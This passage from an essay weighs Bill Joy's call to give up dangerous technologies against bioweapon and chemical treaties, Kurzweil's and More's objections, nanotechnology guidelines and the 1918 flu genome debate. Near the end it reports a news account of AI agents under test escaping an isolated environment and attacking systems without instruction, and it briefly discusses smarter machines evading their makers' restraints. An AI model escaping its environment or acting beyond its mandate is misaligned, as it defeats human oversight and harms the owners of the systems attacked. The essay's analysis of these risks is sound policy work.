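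Western governments learned how large the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States then pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. In January 1991 their experts visited several of the sites. The Soviets admitted nothing, but what the experts saw made them more suspicious. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Russia agreed that year to further visits, but these lapsed within a few years and never reached the main military laboratories. The United States says that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

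The Soviet Union cheated for most of two decades. Others suspected it for much of that time, but a leak and a defector exposed the cheating, rather than any procedure in the treaty. Tucker, in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, blames the lack of any enforcement mechanism. I think another cause was that Soviet scientists didn't believe the Americans had stopped, and inspections might not have changed that. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues took Nixon's announcement for a trick.

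Joy wrote his essay eight years after Yeltsin's admission, but he cited the ban as a reason for hope without mentioning the Soviet programme.

### Why the verification talks failed

Joy thought verifying relinquishment would be a difficult problem but "not an unsolvable" one, partly because diplomats had already done much of the work for the biological weapons treaty. That work was still under way when he wrote. Government experts had studied possible methods in 1992 and 1993, and formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman had a full draft, under which countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

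In July 2001, fifteen months after Joy's essay appeared, the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat, and that it would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Both complaints come from the overlap between weapons work and ordinary biology. Inspectors can't tell a vaccine project from a weapons project unless they see enough to learn how the vaccine works.

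*For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that a growing number of specialists believe true verification of the ban may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes serve both peaceful and military purposes. Joy resisted this conclusion.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it. Earlier that year, Russia had accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity, and the Security Council had rejected the charge. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* lists this dispute among the events that led members to discuss verification again.

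In September 2025 President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* contrasted the speech with more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Fluegel found that the administration had taken no further action by December. He reported that experts disagreed about how useful AI would be, but none expected it to close the verification gap by itself.

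The talks in Geneva have moved slowly. In February 2026, according to CBW Events, members agreed that the next review conference should create another working group to study verification, but not on what that group should cover. In August, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of that session delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, but no country is committed to any paragraph unless all of them accept the whole document.

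They have five days left, from December 7 to 11, before the review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes another dispute, over exports. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help someone build a weapon.

Russia now presents itself as a leading supporter of inspections. The news agency Interfax reported on September 23, 2026, in *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*, that Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov wanted a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. But CBW Events names two countries as having raised objections in recent sessions, Russia and Iran.

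### Chemical weapons, which inspectors can count

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has nearly everything the biological treaty lacks. It took effect in 1997 with a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors checked the declarations and monitored the destruction, which the United States was the last to complete, in July 2023. They have also made thousands of visits to civilian chemical plants. This supports Joy's case, because it shows that a large commercial industry can operate under inspection.

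The treaty has not stopped all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its weapons, but its forces carried out further chemical attacks. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile, and a few months later Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury, which Russia denies. A British official quoted in the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats* called the destruction of chemical weapons one of arms control's "great success stories", and in the same speech accused Russia of still using them. Inspectors are good at confirming that a country has destroyed the weapons it declared, but have a much harder time finding any it left out.

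Biology makes inspectors' work even harder. An army that wants twice as much of a chemical weapon has to make twice as much, but living agents reproduce, so a state can destroy its entire stock and keep the ability to replace it. Joy singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because of this capacity to reproduce. The more a technology has it, the less inspectors can learn from counting stocks.

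### From a weapon to a field of research

Joy can fairly claim that the ban achieved something. The United States destroyed a working arsenal without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and governments that once ran such programmes openly now deny having them. CBW Events notes that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty a major part of the credit. How large a part is hard to know, because generals who found the weapons unreliable might have left them alone without a treaty. But Soviet leaders hid their programme behind medicine factories and lied about the deaths in Sverdlovsk, and they would have had less reason to do so if nobody had cared about the ban.

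The Soviet case is still strong evidence against relying on a treaty alone. Tens of thousands of people worked on forbidden weapons, and other governments could not prove it. How much this matters depends on what one violation can do. The Soviet programme killed people in one city but did not start a global epidemic, and the ban was still worth having afterwards. A ban with the same record would be worthless against a technology that could end humanity the first time anyone built it, which is how the Singularity Institute would classify AI.

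The treaty also does little about the lone attacker who worried Joy most. It binds governments and relies on them to police their citizens. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence was not conclusive on its own. If the FBI was right, the attacker gained his expertise in the kind of defensive research that Nixon had chosen to keep.

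The ban differs most from Joy's proposal in what people had to give up. No company sold biological weapons, no patient needed them, and the armies that had them could manage without them. Biologists kept their laboratories, their pathogens and nearly all of their research questions, and the treaty protects their right to exchange materials and information for peaceful purposes. Joy wanted people to stop pursuing some of the knowledge itself, in fields where companies expected large profits and patients hoped for cures. The ban is a precedent for forbidding one use of a science while the science continues, which is closer to Kurzweil's proposal than to Joy's.

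## Ray Kurzweil's answer: narrow limits and active defence

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, an article for *Interactive Week*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected his remedy. In public debates he often defended Joy against people who thought such machines impossible. He wrote that they disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how large a piece of technology people should give up at once. Joy wanted to give up whole fields, while Kurzweil wanted to give up only particular dangerous designs and build defences against anyone who broke the rules. He called this "fine-grained" relinquishment.

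### Why he thought the dangers were real

Kurzweil thought sceptics wrongly assumed that technology would keep advancing at its present pace. He believed that the pace grows exponentially, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He estimated that it doubles about every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the year 2000's rate.

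He seems to have reached this number by doubling the speed of progress each decade, which gives $10 \times (2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{10}) = 20{,}460$ years. That applies each decade's final speed to the whole decade, and a smooth curve gives about 14,800 years. A bigger problem is that he named no unit of progress. People can measure the speed of a chip or the resolution of a brain scanner, but doubling either doesn't show that technology as a whole is advancing twice as fast, or that a self-copying machine is near. In his exchange with Dertouzos, Kurzweil said nanotechnologists agreed that self-replication would be feasible in the 2020s, if not sooner, but more than half of that decade has passed without a self-copying machine.

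### Four objections to giving up a whole field

Kurzweil argued that a long trend towards smaller parts is leading to nanotechnology, and that many separate projects with different goals are driving it. There is no single project to cancel, so a government that wanted to stop nanotechnology would have to stop much of industry. The argument is right about the small transistors and thin coatings that companies now sell as nanotechnology. It is less convincing about Drexler's replicators, because somebody would still have to decide to design a machine that copies itself, however small transistors become.

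To show that benefits and dangers come together, Kurzweil quoted an unnamed "observer" and then revealed that it was Kaczynski. He had used the same device in his book, where it startled Joy. Kaczynski had written that people can't keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad, because medicine, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, computing and a rich economy. Kurzweil agreed, though he thought the balance of good and bad was far more favourable than Kaczynski did.

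Kurzweil's agreement that the good and bad parts of technology are entangled sits awkwardly with his proposal to drop only the bad parts. Both can hold only if the parts are inseparable across a whole field but separable in particular designs. That may be true of nanotechnology, if a factory that cannot copy itself can make the same goods as one that can. It is harder to believe of virology, where the same research can serve both vaccines and weapons.

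Kurzweil also asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that all bioengineered treatments were cancelled because someone might one day misuse the technology. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS drugs. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he claimed that each year's delay in treatments for heart disease led to a million American deaths. About 650,000 Americans were dying of heart disease each year, so even a perfect cure could not have saved a million. But he was right that a halt in biotechnology would harm people who are already ill.

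Kurzweil's remaining objection was that a ban would drive the work underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the expertise. Responsible scientists who might have built defences would lose the tools to do so. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme gives this some support, but it had a superpower's budget, which terrorists would lack.

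Kurzweil's argument about underground work is also hard to reconcile with his argument about miniaturization. If nanotechnology grows out of countless open projects, a terrorist cell could hardly finish the work after those projects had stopped. Kurzweil wrote that ethics and regulation would not impede underground work. A shortage of suppliers, colleagues and money would, however. His argument is strongest where the dangerous method is already public and cheap, which is much truer of genetics than of nanotechnology.

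### Max More: a fantasy or a dystopia

Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, had attacked Joy more fiercely five months earlier. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that relinquishment could not work and would be wrong even if it did. He credited Kurzweil with the practical objection but put it more bluntly. He argued that six billion people would never all refuse technologies that offered them cures and weapons, and that governments had failed to stop even nuclear weapons from spreading. He therefore called voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and said that adding coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia".

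Many arrangements are possible between universal agreement and a police state, and chemical weapons inspections are one of them. But inspectors don't catch everyone, and Joy feared a technology with which one failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who accepts that premise will find More's dilemma hard to escape.

More recognised that the same objection weakens fine-grained relinquishment. He thought narrow limits could reduce accidents among developers who accepted them, but that less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse. Since relinquishing alone would amount to unilateral disarmament, he concluded that open societies should speed up, so that they would have the best defences when someone else attacked or made a mistake. But any country that considers itself responsible can use this argument, and each one that hurries gives the others a reason to hurry too.

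More's moral argument was that Joy reasoned like Pascal, who recommended belief in God because belief requires little and unbelief might mean losing everything. In More's view, Joy had made global relinquishment look like a good bet by ignoring the harm it would do and its chance of success, which More put at practically zero. He counted as harm the deaths from diseases that the technologies might cure, and from ageing, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity".

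This argument depends on how many deaths GNR would prevent. With six billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about 60 million lives on average. More than 50 million people were dying each year from all causes. If GNR would end disease and ageing, a year's delay would therefore lose nearly as many lives as one percentage point of extinction risk, and More has a case. The delay would lose far fewer if GNR brought only somewhat better medicine. Anyone who also counts future generations, as Bostrom did, will accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety.

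Apart from such calculations, More found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and said that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds. He suspected that he and Joy had different values as well as different beliefs about the facts.

### Guidelines, surveillance and immune systems

Instead of broad relinquishment, Kurzweil proposed professional guidelines, regulators, computer-assisted police surveillance, and an "immune system" for each technology. He suggested guidelines under which nanotechnologists would refuse to build anything that could copy itself in nature, and replicators would use Merkle's broadcast architecture.

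Kurzweil's narrow ban would also require surveillance, although he and More objected that Joy's plan would need a police state. Someone would have to find the lone biologist who ignored the ban. Kurzweil acknowledged the tension with privacy, citing the dispute over Carnivore, the FBI's system for reading e-mail. By 2005 he expected people to have software running in their bodies and brains by the 2020s, and he thought governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. Such monitoring would be more intimate than any inspection Joy proposed for companies.

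*The Singularity Is Near* turned these ideas into a programme. Kurzweil wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, at first mostly on antiviral drugs. He also wanted faster approval of medicines and random blood tests to detect unknown pathogens. He accepted that well-defined, temporary moratoriums might sometimes be necessary, as in genetics in 1975.

His proposed immune system for nanotechnology was more speculative. He imagined an attacker whose machines first spread secretly through the living world until they made up one part in a thousand trillion of its carbon. At a signal, they would all begin to copy themselves where they were. Multiplying a thousand trillionfold takes about 50 doublings, which at 100 seconds each would take less than 90 minutes. Seventeen minutes before the end, the machines would still have consumed only about a thousandth of the biomass. By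 then it would be too late to start designing a defence, so Kurzweil concluded that one would have to be in place beforehand.

Joy had objected that such a shield might attack what it was supposed to protect. Kurzweil answered that people get autoimmune diseases, but nobody would choose to live without an immune system. This comparison understates the shield's risk, because evolution tested immune systems on vast numbers of animals, and when one failed, only that animal died. There is only one biosphere to test a shield on. Kurzweil (2006) also conceded that a self-copying shield, spread through the biosphere in advance, would look just like the first stage of the attack. He asked, "But how can you tell?" and answered only that people must make sure the shield is friendly.

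### The computer virus as a test case

Kurzweil's one real example of a technological immune system was the defence against computer viruses. These viruses copy themselves, and when they first appeared people feared they might destroy the networks they spread through. Programmers developed defences that largely worked. According to Kurzweil, the damage from viruses was "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people got from computers and communication links.

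He cited no source for this. Estimates of virus damage at the time, which were rough and possibly much too high, ran to around $10 billion a year. If that was a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers and networks, those benefits were worth $10 trillion a year, about as much as the entire output of the American economy in 2000. When Kurzweil reused the passage in 2005, he replaced the number with "a small fraction", a weaker claim that is surely true.

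Even a correct ratio would not answer Joy's concern, because it averages thousands of attacks, most of them minor, and Joy feared a single very bad one. Antivirus companies also learn from infections, so a new virus usually has to harm somebody before everyone else is protected. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that people can't rely on trial and error with existential risks. But it was trial and error that he described in the same chapter when he explained that defences against computer viruses had developed through small responses to each new challenge.

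Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and replied that this strengthened his case. He argued that people write more viruses because they expect to do no serious harm, and that others respond fairly calmly for the same reason. Against something lethal, he wrote, the response "on all levels will be vastly more intense".

Most virus writers probably would stop if they thought they might kill people. But Joy worried about the few who want to kill, and they would find a lethal technology more attractive. A more intense response may also be too slow. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within hours, and owners can restore ruined computers from backups, but a vaccine takes months or years and deaths in the meantime are irreversible. Kurzweil partly conceded this in 2005, when he wrote that slow regulation left him less confident about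 biotechnology than about software, and he proposed loosening the regulation.

Joy thought even the success in containing software viruses was partly luck. He told Reiss in 2003 that nobody had yet released a virus that erased people's disk drives, though it wasn't hard to imagine someone doing so. In 2017 the NotPetya worm came close, permanently scrambling disks at companies in many countries, but the internet survived, as Kurzweil would have predicted.

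### Joy's reply

Joy's best answer developed his earlier point that a shield against replicators could not be allowed to fail even once. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy* (*Wild Duck Review*, 2000), he argued that defenders would have to stop every engineered virus, including previously unseen kinds. That would require a perfect immune system, which he called impossible. The arithmetic supports him, since a defence that stops 99 attacks out of 100 has only about a 37 percent chance of stopping 100 in a row.

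This argument is decisive only if every attack that gets through is a catastrophe, as it would be with a replicator that could eat the biosphere in 90 minutes. People have more time to respond to disease. Doctors eradicated smallpox with imperfect vaccination and quarantine because they could contain an outbreak after it had begun.

Joy also told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about an ordinary business venture with disastrous, unforeseen results. This is a good reply to the underground argument, since Kurzweil and More both assumed that open, legitimate work was safer. If the worst danger is an accident at a respectable company, a ban that stops respectable companies removes that danger, even if terrorists carry on. Joy was not consistent about this, though, since he told Garreau the same year that the problem was rogue individuals. As for the sick, he told Reiss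 that clean water would do more against disease than high-tech medicine, which is a fair point about the world's poor but doesn't help someone with cancer.

By 2006 Joy had moved some way towards Kurzweil. Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, reported that Joy's venture capital firm had raised $200 million for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. Joy wanted antiviral drugs, better surveillance, rapid tests and vaccines that companies could make quickly, a list close to Kurzweil's. He still thought scientists should stop publishing the genetic sequences of pathogens. He also suggested using insurance to make the cost of a possible catastrophe part of the cost of doing business, so that companies would withdraw the most dangerous products. He now said he did not believe humanity would become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess".

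### Machines more intelligent than their makers

This exchange was almost entirely about things that copy themselves. In 2000 Kurzweil asked who could be sure that highly intelligent robots would stay "reliably friendly to mere humans", then moved on to other matters. His defences don't answer that question. For example, a replicator that has to get its instructions from a central computer is safe only as long as it isn't intelligent enough to get around that requirement.

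Kurzweil himself acknowledged in 2006 that active defence has a limit, because a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat. Nanotechnology could protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent machines could protect them from nanotechnology, but he had no defence to propose against the intelligent machines themselves. If a system is more intelligent than you and intends to destroy you, he said, "there is really not much you can do about it".

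In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI as a possible remedy and repeated his warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its makers must get the design right the first time. He found such proposals useful for discussion, but thought no one could yet guarantee that a future AI would hold human values. He hoped instead to rely on an open market, where each step towards strong AI (AI at or above the human level) would have to win acceptance from customers. He also expected people to merge with the machines, so that AI would reflect human values "because it will be us". He admitted this was vague and not foolproof.

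The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought it far too weak. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) asked, "But which of us?" He expected the rich and powerful to get the enhancements first. He also pointed out that people build and control nuclear weapons, yet nobody concludes that an open market should handle them. Joy had made a related point to Reiss, saying that investors kept putting money into genomics, nanotechnology and robotics "because they don't have to pay the bill" if something goes wrong. Customers can reject a product that harms them, but they can't factor the risk of a disaster that would kill everyone into the price.

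Hibbard also challenged Kurzweil's claim that a greater intelligence will always get round restraints designed by a lesser one. He argued that a machine will not do so if its designers build it not to want to. The Singularity Institute placed its hopes in the same idea. The designers would still have to get the machine's goals right at the first attempt, a problem Kurzweil took from Yudkowsky.

### What Kurzweil says now

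In spring 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to pause work on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he hadn't signed. He thought the criterion too vague, feared that those who paused would fall behind those who didn't, and listed the benefits AI could bring to medicine, education and energy. He believed people could deal with the safety concerns "in a more tailored way". He had made much the same objections to Joy in 2000, although a six-month pause is a far smaller step than giving up a field.

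His most recent book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out the following year. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an article adapted from it, Kurzweil (2024) still cited market acceptance as a reason for hope and still expected human thinking to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s. But he now gave more weight to making AI systems themselves safe. He singled out research on getting an AI to report everything relevant that it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear. He also welcomed early regulation such as the European Union's AI Act.

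Kurzweil also acknowledged that military powers have strong reasons to race for superintelligent AI and may neglect safety in the process. This weakens his market argument, because an army does not have to win over customers. He took comfort from humanity's restraint with nuclear weapons, but those require rare materials and large facilities, which Joy thought GNR would not need. Kurzweil has a professional stake in the question as well. A 2025 review published by the Cato Institute described him as a principal researcher and "AI visionary" at Google.

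By September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Google's competitor Anthropic, was asking for something in between. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Amodei would not give up the field or any particular design. His plan still faces Kurzweil's objection that those who slow down may fall behind. He called for AI companies in democratic countries to adopt common standards, with government support where necessary.

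One of Amodei's reasons was an incident that also bears on the comparison with computer viruses. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* reported that a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. An ordinary virus follows fixed instructions that an antivirus company can study at leisure, but these agents worked out what to do as they went along. By Kurzweil's rule, a defence against them has to be more intelligent than they are, which probably means using another AI.

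## Narrow limits in practice: nanotechnology guidelines and the 1918 influenza genome

Kurzweil's example of relinquishment "at the right level" was a rule that nanotechnologists had written for themselves, not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. He praised the rule in an article for *CIO Magazine*, which the Foresight Institute excerpted as *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*. As far as anyone knows, nobody has broken the rule. In 2005 he and Joy asked for another narrow limit, on publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, but the genome was already online and is still there.

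### The Foresight guidelines

Drexler, Merkle and ten others drafted the rule over a weekend in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. They discussed it at further meetings and invited Joy, who wanted to give up nanotechnology, to one in May 2000. According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, he made several constructive suggestions, including that developers be required to carry insurance. The institute announced the first public version a month later, in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

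The guidelines allowed replicators but set out several ways to keep them from copying themselves in nature. A replicator should depend on a fuel or an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it cannot function if it escapes. It should also stop working after a set date. Developers should encrypt any blueprint it carries so that a single copying error garbles the whole blueprint.

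The encryption is meant to prevent evolution. When a bacterium copies its DNA with one mistake, the offspring usually still works, and once in a while it works better. Over many generations, similar mistakes might produce a replicator that no longer needed its vitamin. But if the plan is encrypted so that one wrong digit scrambles all of it, a faulty copy will almost certainly not work, and natural selection has nothing to act on. Encryption does not stop an engineer who has the key from changing the design.

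Merkle's broadcast architecture goes further by removing the blueprint from the machine that does the building. Living cells carry their own plans, and so did Drexler's assembler of 1986. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that Merkle instead put the plans in a separate central computer, which can be large and under direct human control. It sends instructions one small step at a time to a great many tiny constructors, which carry them out. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Merkle called the constructors "gutless wonders" because they can barely interpret an order such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left". A constructor that escapes no longer receives instructions, so it can't build anything.

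An audience member at Stanford had objected that such a machine would also accept bad instructions. Foresight wanted developers to encrypt the instructions, which would help as long as nobody stole the key.

The Foresight guidelines did not endorse a treaty. According to the guidelines, a 100 percent effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. If 10,000 laboratories could build a replicator, that 0.01 percent would be one laboratory. The guidelines' own rule has the same weakness, because one laboratory that ignored it could release a replicator. The best reply is Kurzweil's argument that under a narrow rule the other 9,999 could still build a defence.

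The guidelines were voluntary, though their authors hoped they would one day become specific enough to enforce by law, with random inspections and stiff penalties. The first company to support them was Zyvex, which employed two of their authors, Merkle and Freitas. In 2003, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a House bill called for a study of whether standards were needed for self-replicating machines, their release into nature and defences against them. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

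### A rule that nobody has been able to break

Drexler and Phoenix's 2004 paper made the rule much easier to follow. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, a later version of the rules, Jacobstein (2006) defined an autonomous replicator as a machine that contains all the equipment needed to build another like itself, along with the instructions and the means to read them. The broadcast architecture removes the instructions from the machine. Drexler and Phoenix argued that a manufacturer has no use for a machine with all that equipment either.

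In the factory they had in mind, each molecular machine does one job on an assembly line that joins small parts into larger ones until the product is big enough to use. Jacobstein wrote that a machine taken out of the line would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

In 2000 Foresight had allowed replicators as long as they could not survive outside. After the paper appeared, it could ask for more, and the fourth version of the *Foresight Guidelines* called for manufacturers to use no self-replicating machines at all and for other developers to avoid them "except in approved and controlled circumstances". This version also turned the rules into scorecards, on which scientists, companies and governments could grade their own compliance from 0 to 5. Nobody knew how to build a replicator, so everyone could claim full marks for not using one.

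As of 2026, still nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler, and Merkle's undated website describes molecular manufacturing systems as "today theoretical". Jacobstein thought in 2006 that they might take more than a decade to develop, and two decades have now passed. Rule-making has meanwhile concentrated on existing nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute joined an American advisory group on international standards in 2005, and *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* lists working groups on terminology, measurement, health and safety, and materials, but none on replicators.

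Nobody has yet had the chance to break the rule, so it has not been tested on a company with a profitable replicator or an army with a useful one. It may still have been worth writing, since people can agree on a rule more easily before they have products to lose. If Drexler and Phoenix are right, companies will never want a replicator. Jacobstein accepted that terrorists might still, with considerable difficulty, build one as a weapon. He wanted an "immune system" ready in advance, though he conceded Joy's point that it might attack what it was protecting.

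### Asilomar, the precedent

Foresight modeled its guidelines on the rules for recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. In 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a few experiments still off limits. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, the same idea as Foresight's artificial vitamin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

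The biologists, unlike the nanotechnologists, could have broken their rules. The Foresight Institute was impressed that even privately funded researchers, who had no obligation to submit their plans for review, kept doing so. Compliance was easier because only a few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on government grants. Biologists could also tell fairly easily whether a planned experiment involved joining DNA from two species. They gave up fairly little by waiting, because the organisers always intended the pause to end, and NIH relaxed its guidelines as experience accumulated.

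It is much harder to say what the rules prevented. No recombinant organism has caused an epidemic, but this may be because the danger was small to begin with, as Smarr thought. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet weapons programme later used the same techniques. The pause is good evidence that scientists will wait when they trust one another to wait, but it doesn't show how people who want to do harm would act.

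### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 two teams completed and published the genome of the virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and described experiments with a reconstructed version. The full sequence went into GenBank, a public database. Within days, Kurzweil called for "immediate steps" to remove the data, according to KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005). His article with Joy appeared in *The New York Times* on October 17, according to the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication*.

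Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called publishing the genome "extremely foolish". They argued that no responsible scientist would publish precise designs for an atomic bomb, and that the genome was more dangerous. A bomb in a modern city might kill a million people, whereas a highly contagious and deadly virus could kill tens of millions. This particular virus may kill fewer, because its descendants have circulated for decades and left many people with some immunity, but even a small fraction of that number would be a disaster.

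Under Kurzweil and Joy's proposal, scientists could still study the virus, publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might explain why it was so deadly, and share the full sequence with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. They admitted that un-publishing the genome would be "a bit like trying to gather the horses back into the barn", but they wanted scientific organisations to agree internationally to limit the publication of such sequences. They also wanted "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against natural and artificial viruses.

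In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (2005), Anthony Fauci, head of the US government's infectious disease institute, and Julie Gerberding, head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had already made the case for publishing. They announced that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, had unanimously endorsed publication. They were worried about H5N1 bird flu, which had infected at least 116 people in four Asian countries and killed 60 of them, but did not yet spread easily between people. Comparison with the 1918 virus suggested that H5N1 had acquired five of ten genetic changes associated with human-to-human spread. Laboratories with the sequence could watch for the other five and look for new drugs and vaccines.

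Fauci and Gerberding added that the techniques were not new, and that a worldwide ban on research into such viruses would be "impossible and counterproductive". Kurzweil and Joy never proposed such a ban. They disagreed with the officials over whether sharing the genome only with approved scientists would have brought most of the benefit. It probably would have for the main influenza laboratories, but it would have excluded scientists whom nobody had thought to approve, and Fauci and Gerberding wanted as many scientists as possible to take part.

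They weighed the question unevenly, though, setting "certain benefits" against "theoretical risks" when nobody had yet made a drug or vaccine from the sequence. Gerberding was also defending her own agency, since CDC scientists had reconstructed the virus.

The review came late and had no power to stop publication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* describes how the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted at the last minute that the board examine the paper due to appear in *Science*. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* reports that the late objections nearly prevented publication. But the editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, said the journal could and would have published the paper regardless of the board's decision, because government policy placed no restrictions on unclassified research. His remark makes it hard to accept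 what the biologist Phillip Sharp had written in the same journal, that the public could be reassured that the system was working.

The 1918 influenza genome should have been easy to withhold, because a few scientists, editors and officials controlled the sequence and everyone knew exactly what it was. They published it because they thought withholding it would lead to more deaths. Once it was public, it could no longer be relinquished, which was the problem Joy had warned of in 2000. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the genome as a weapon in the 21 years since.

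### Pausing experiments on viruses

The same board was more cautious in 2011, when two teams reported that they had made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. The board asked the journals to leave out some details, a response that Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, contrast with its quick approval in 2005. It soon reversed itself. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, its members voted unanimously to recommend publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other. In January 2012, before those votes, 39 researchers had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

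A longer pause followed in 2014, after American government laboratories mishandled anthrax, contaminated a harmless flu sample with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The White House stopped funding experiments that scientists could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The health department lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review such proposals one at a time. Both pauses seem to have held for much the same reasons as the one before Asilomar. Relatively few people did the work, much of the money came from one government, and everyone expected to resume it.

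The reviews that replaced the pause are harder to defend. In seven years the department reviewed only four proposals. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pathogens of this kind. Epstein concludes that either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review, and he finds neither explanation reassuring. The definition depended on what an experiment was likely to produce, which scientists don't fully know until they have done it.

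Disagreement about what counts as "gain-of-function" research also makes it hard to forbid. In a 2021 Senate hearing, Fauci and Senator Rand Paul argued furiously about whether NIH had funded such research in Wuhan. Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, whereas Fauci meant only work that required the special review. The rules also did not cover privately funded research, however the term was defined.

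The United States tightened its rules again in 2026. Renz's hostile commentary *Gain-of-Function Is Back* (2026) notes that President Trump's order of May 2025 had only suspended domestic funding until officials wrote a new policy. They released that policy in July 2026. It prohibits federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", and institutions that break the rules may lose eligibility for funding for up to five years (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026).

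Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens, but this one can apply to any biological agent if the research might cause serious harm. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The virologist Wain-Hobson is much happier with the policy, and notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that it prohibits resurrecting the 1918 virus, so the government will no longer fund the kind of work it defended in 2005.

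### Mirror bacteria

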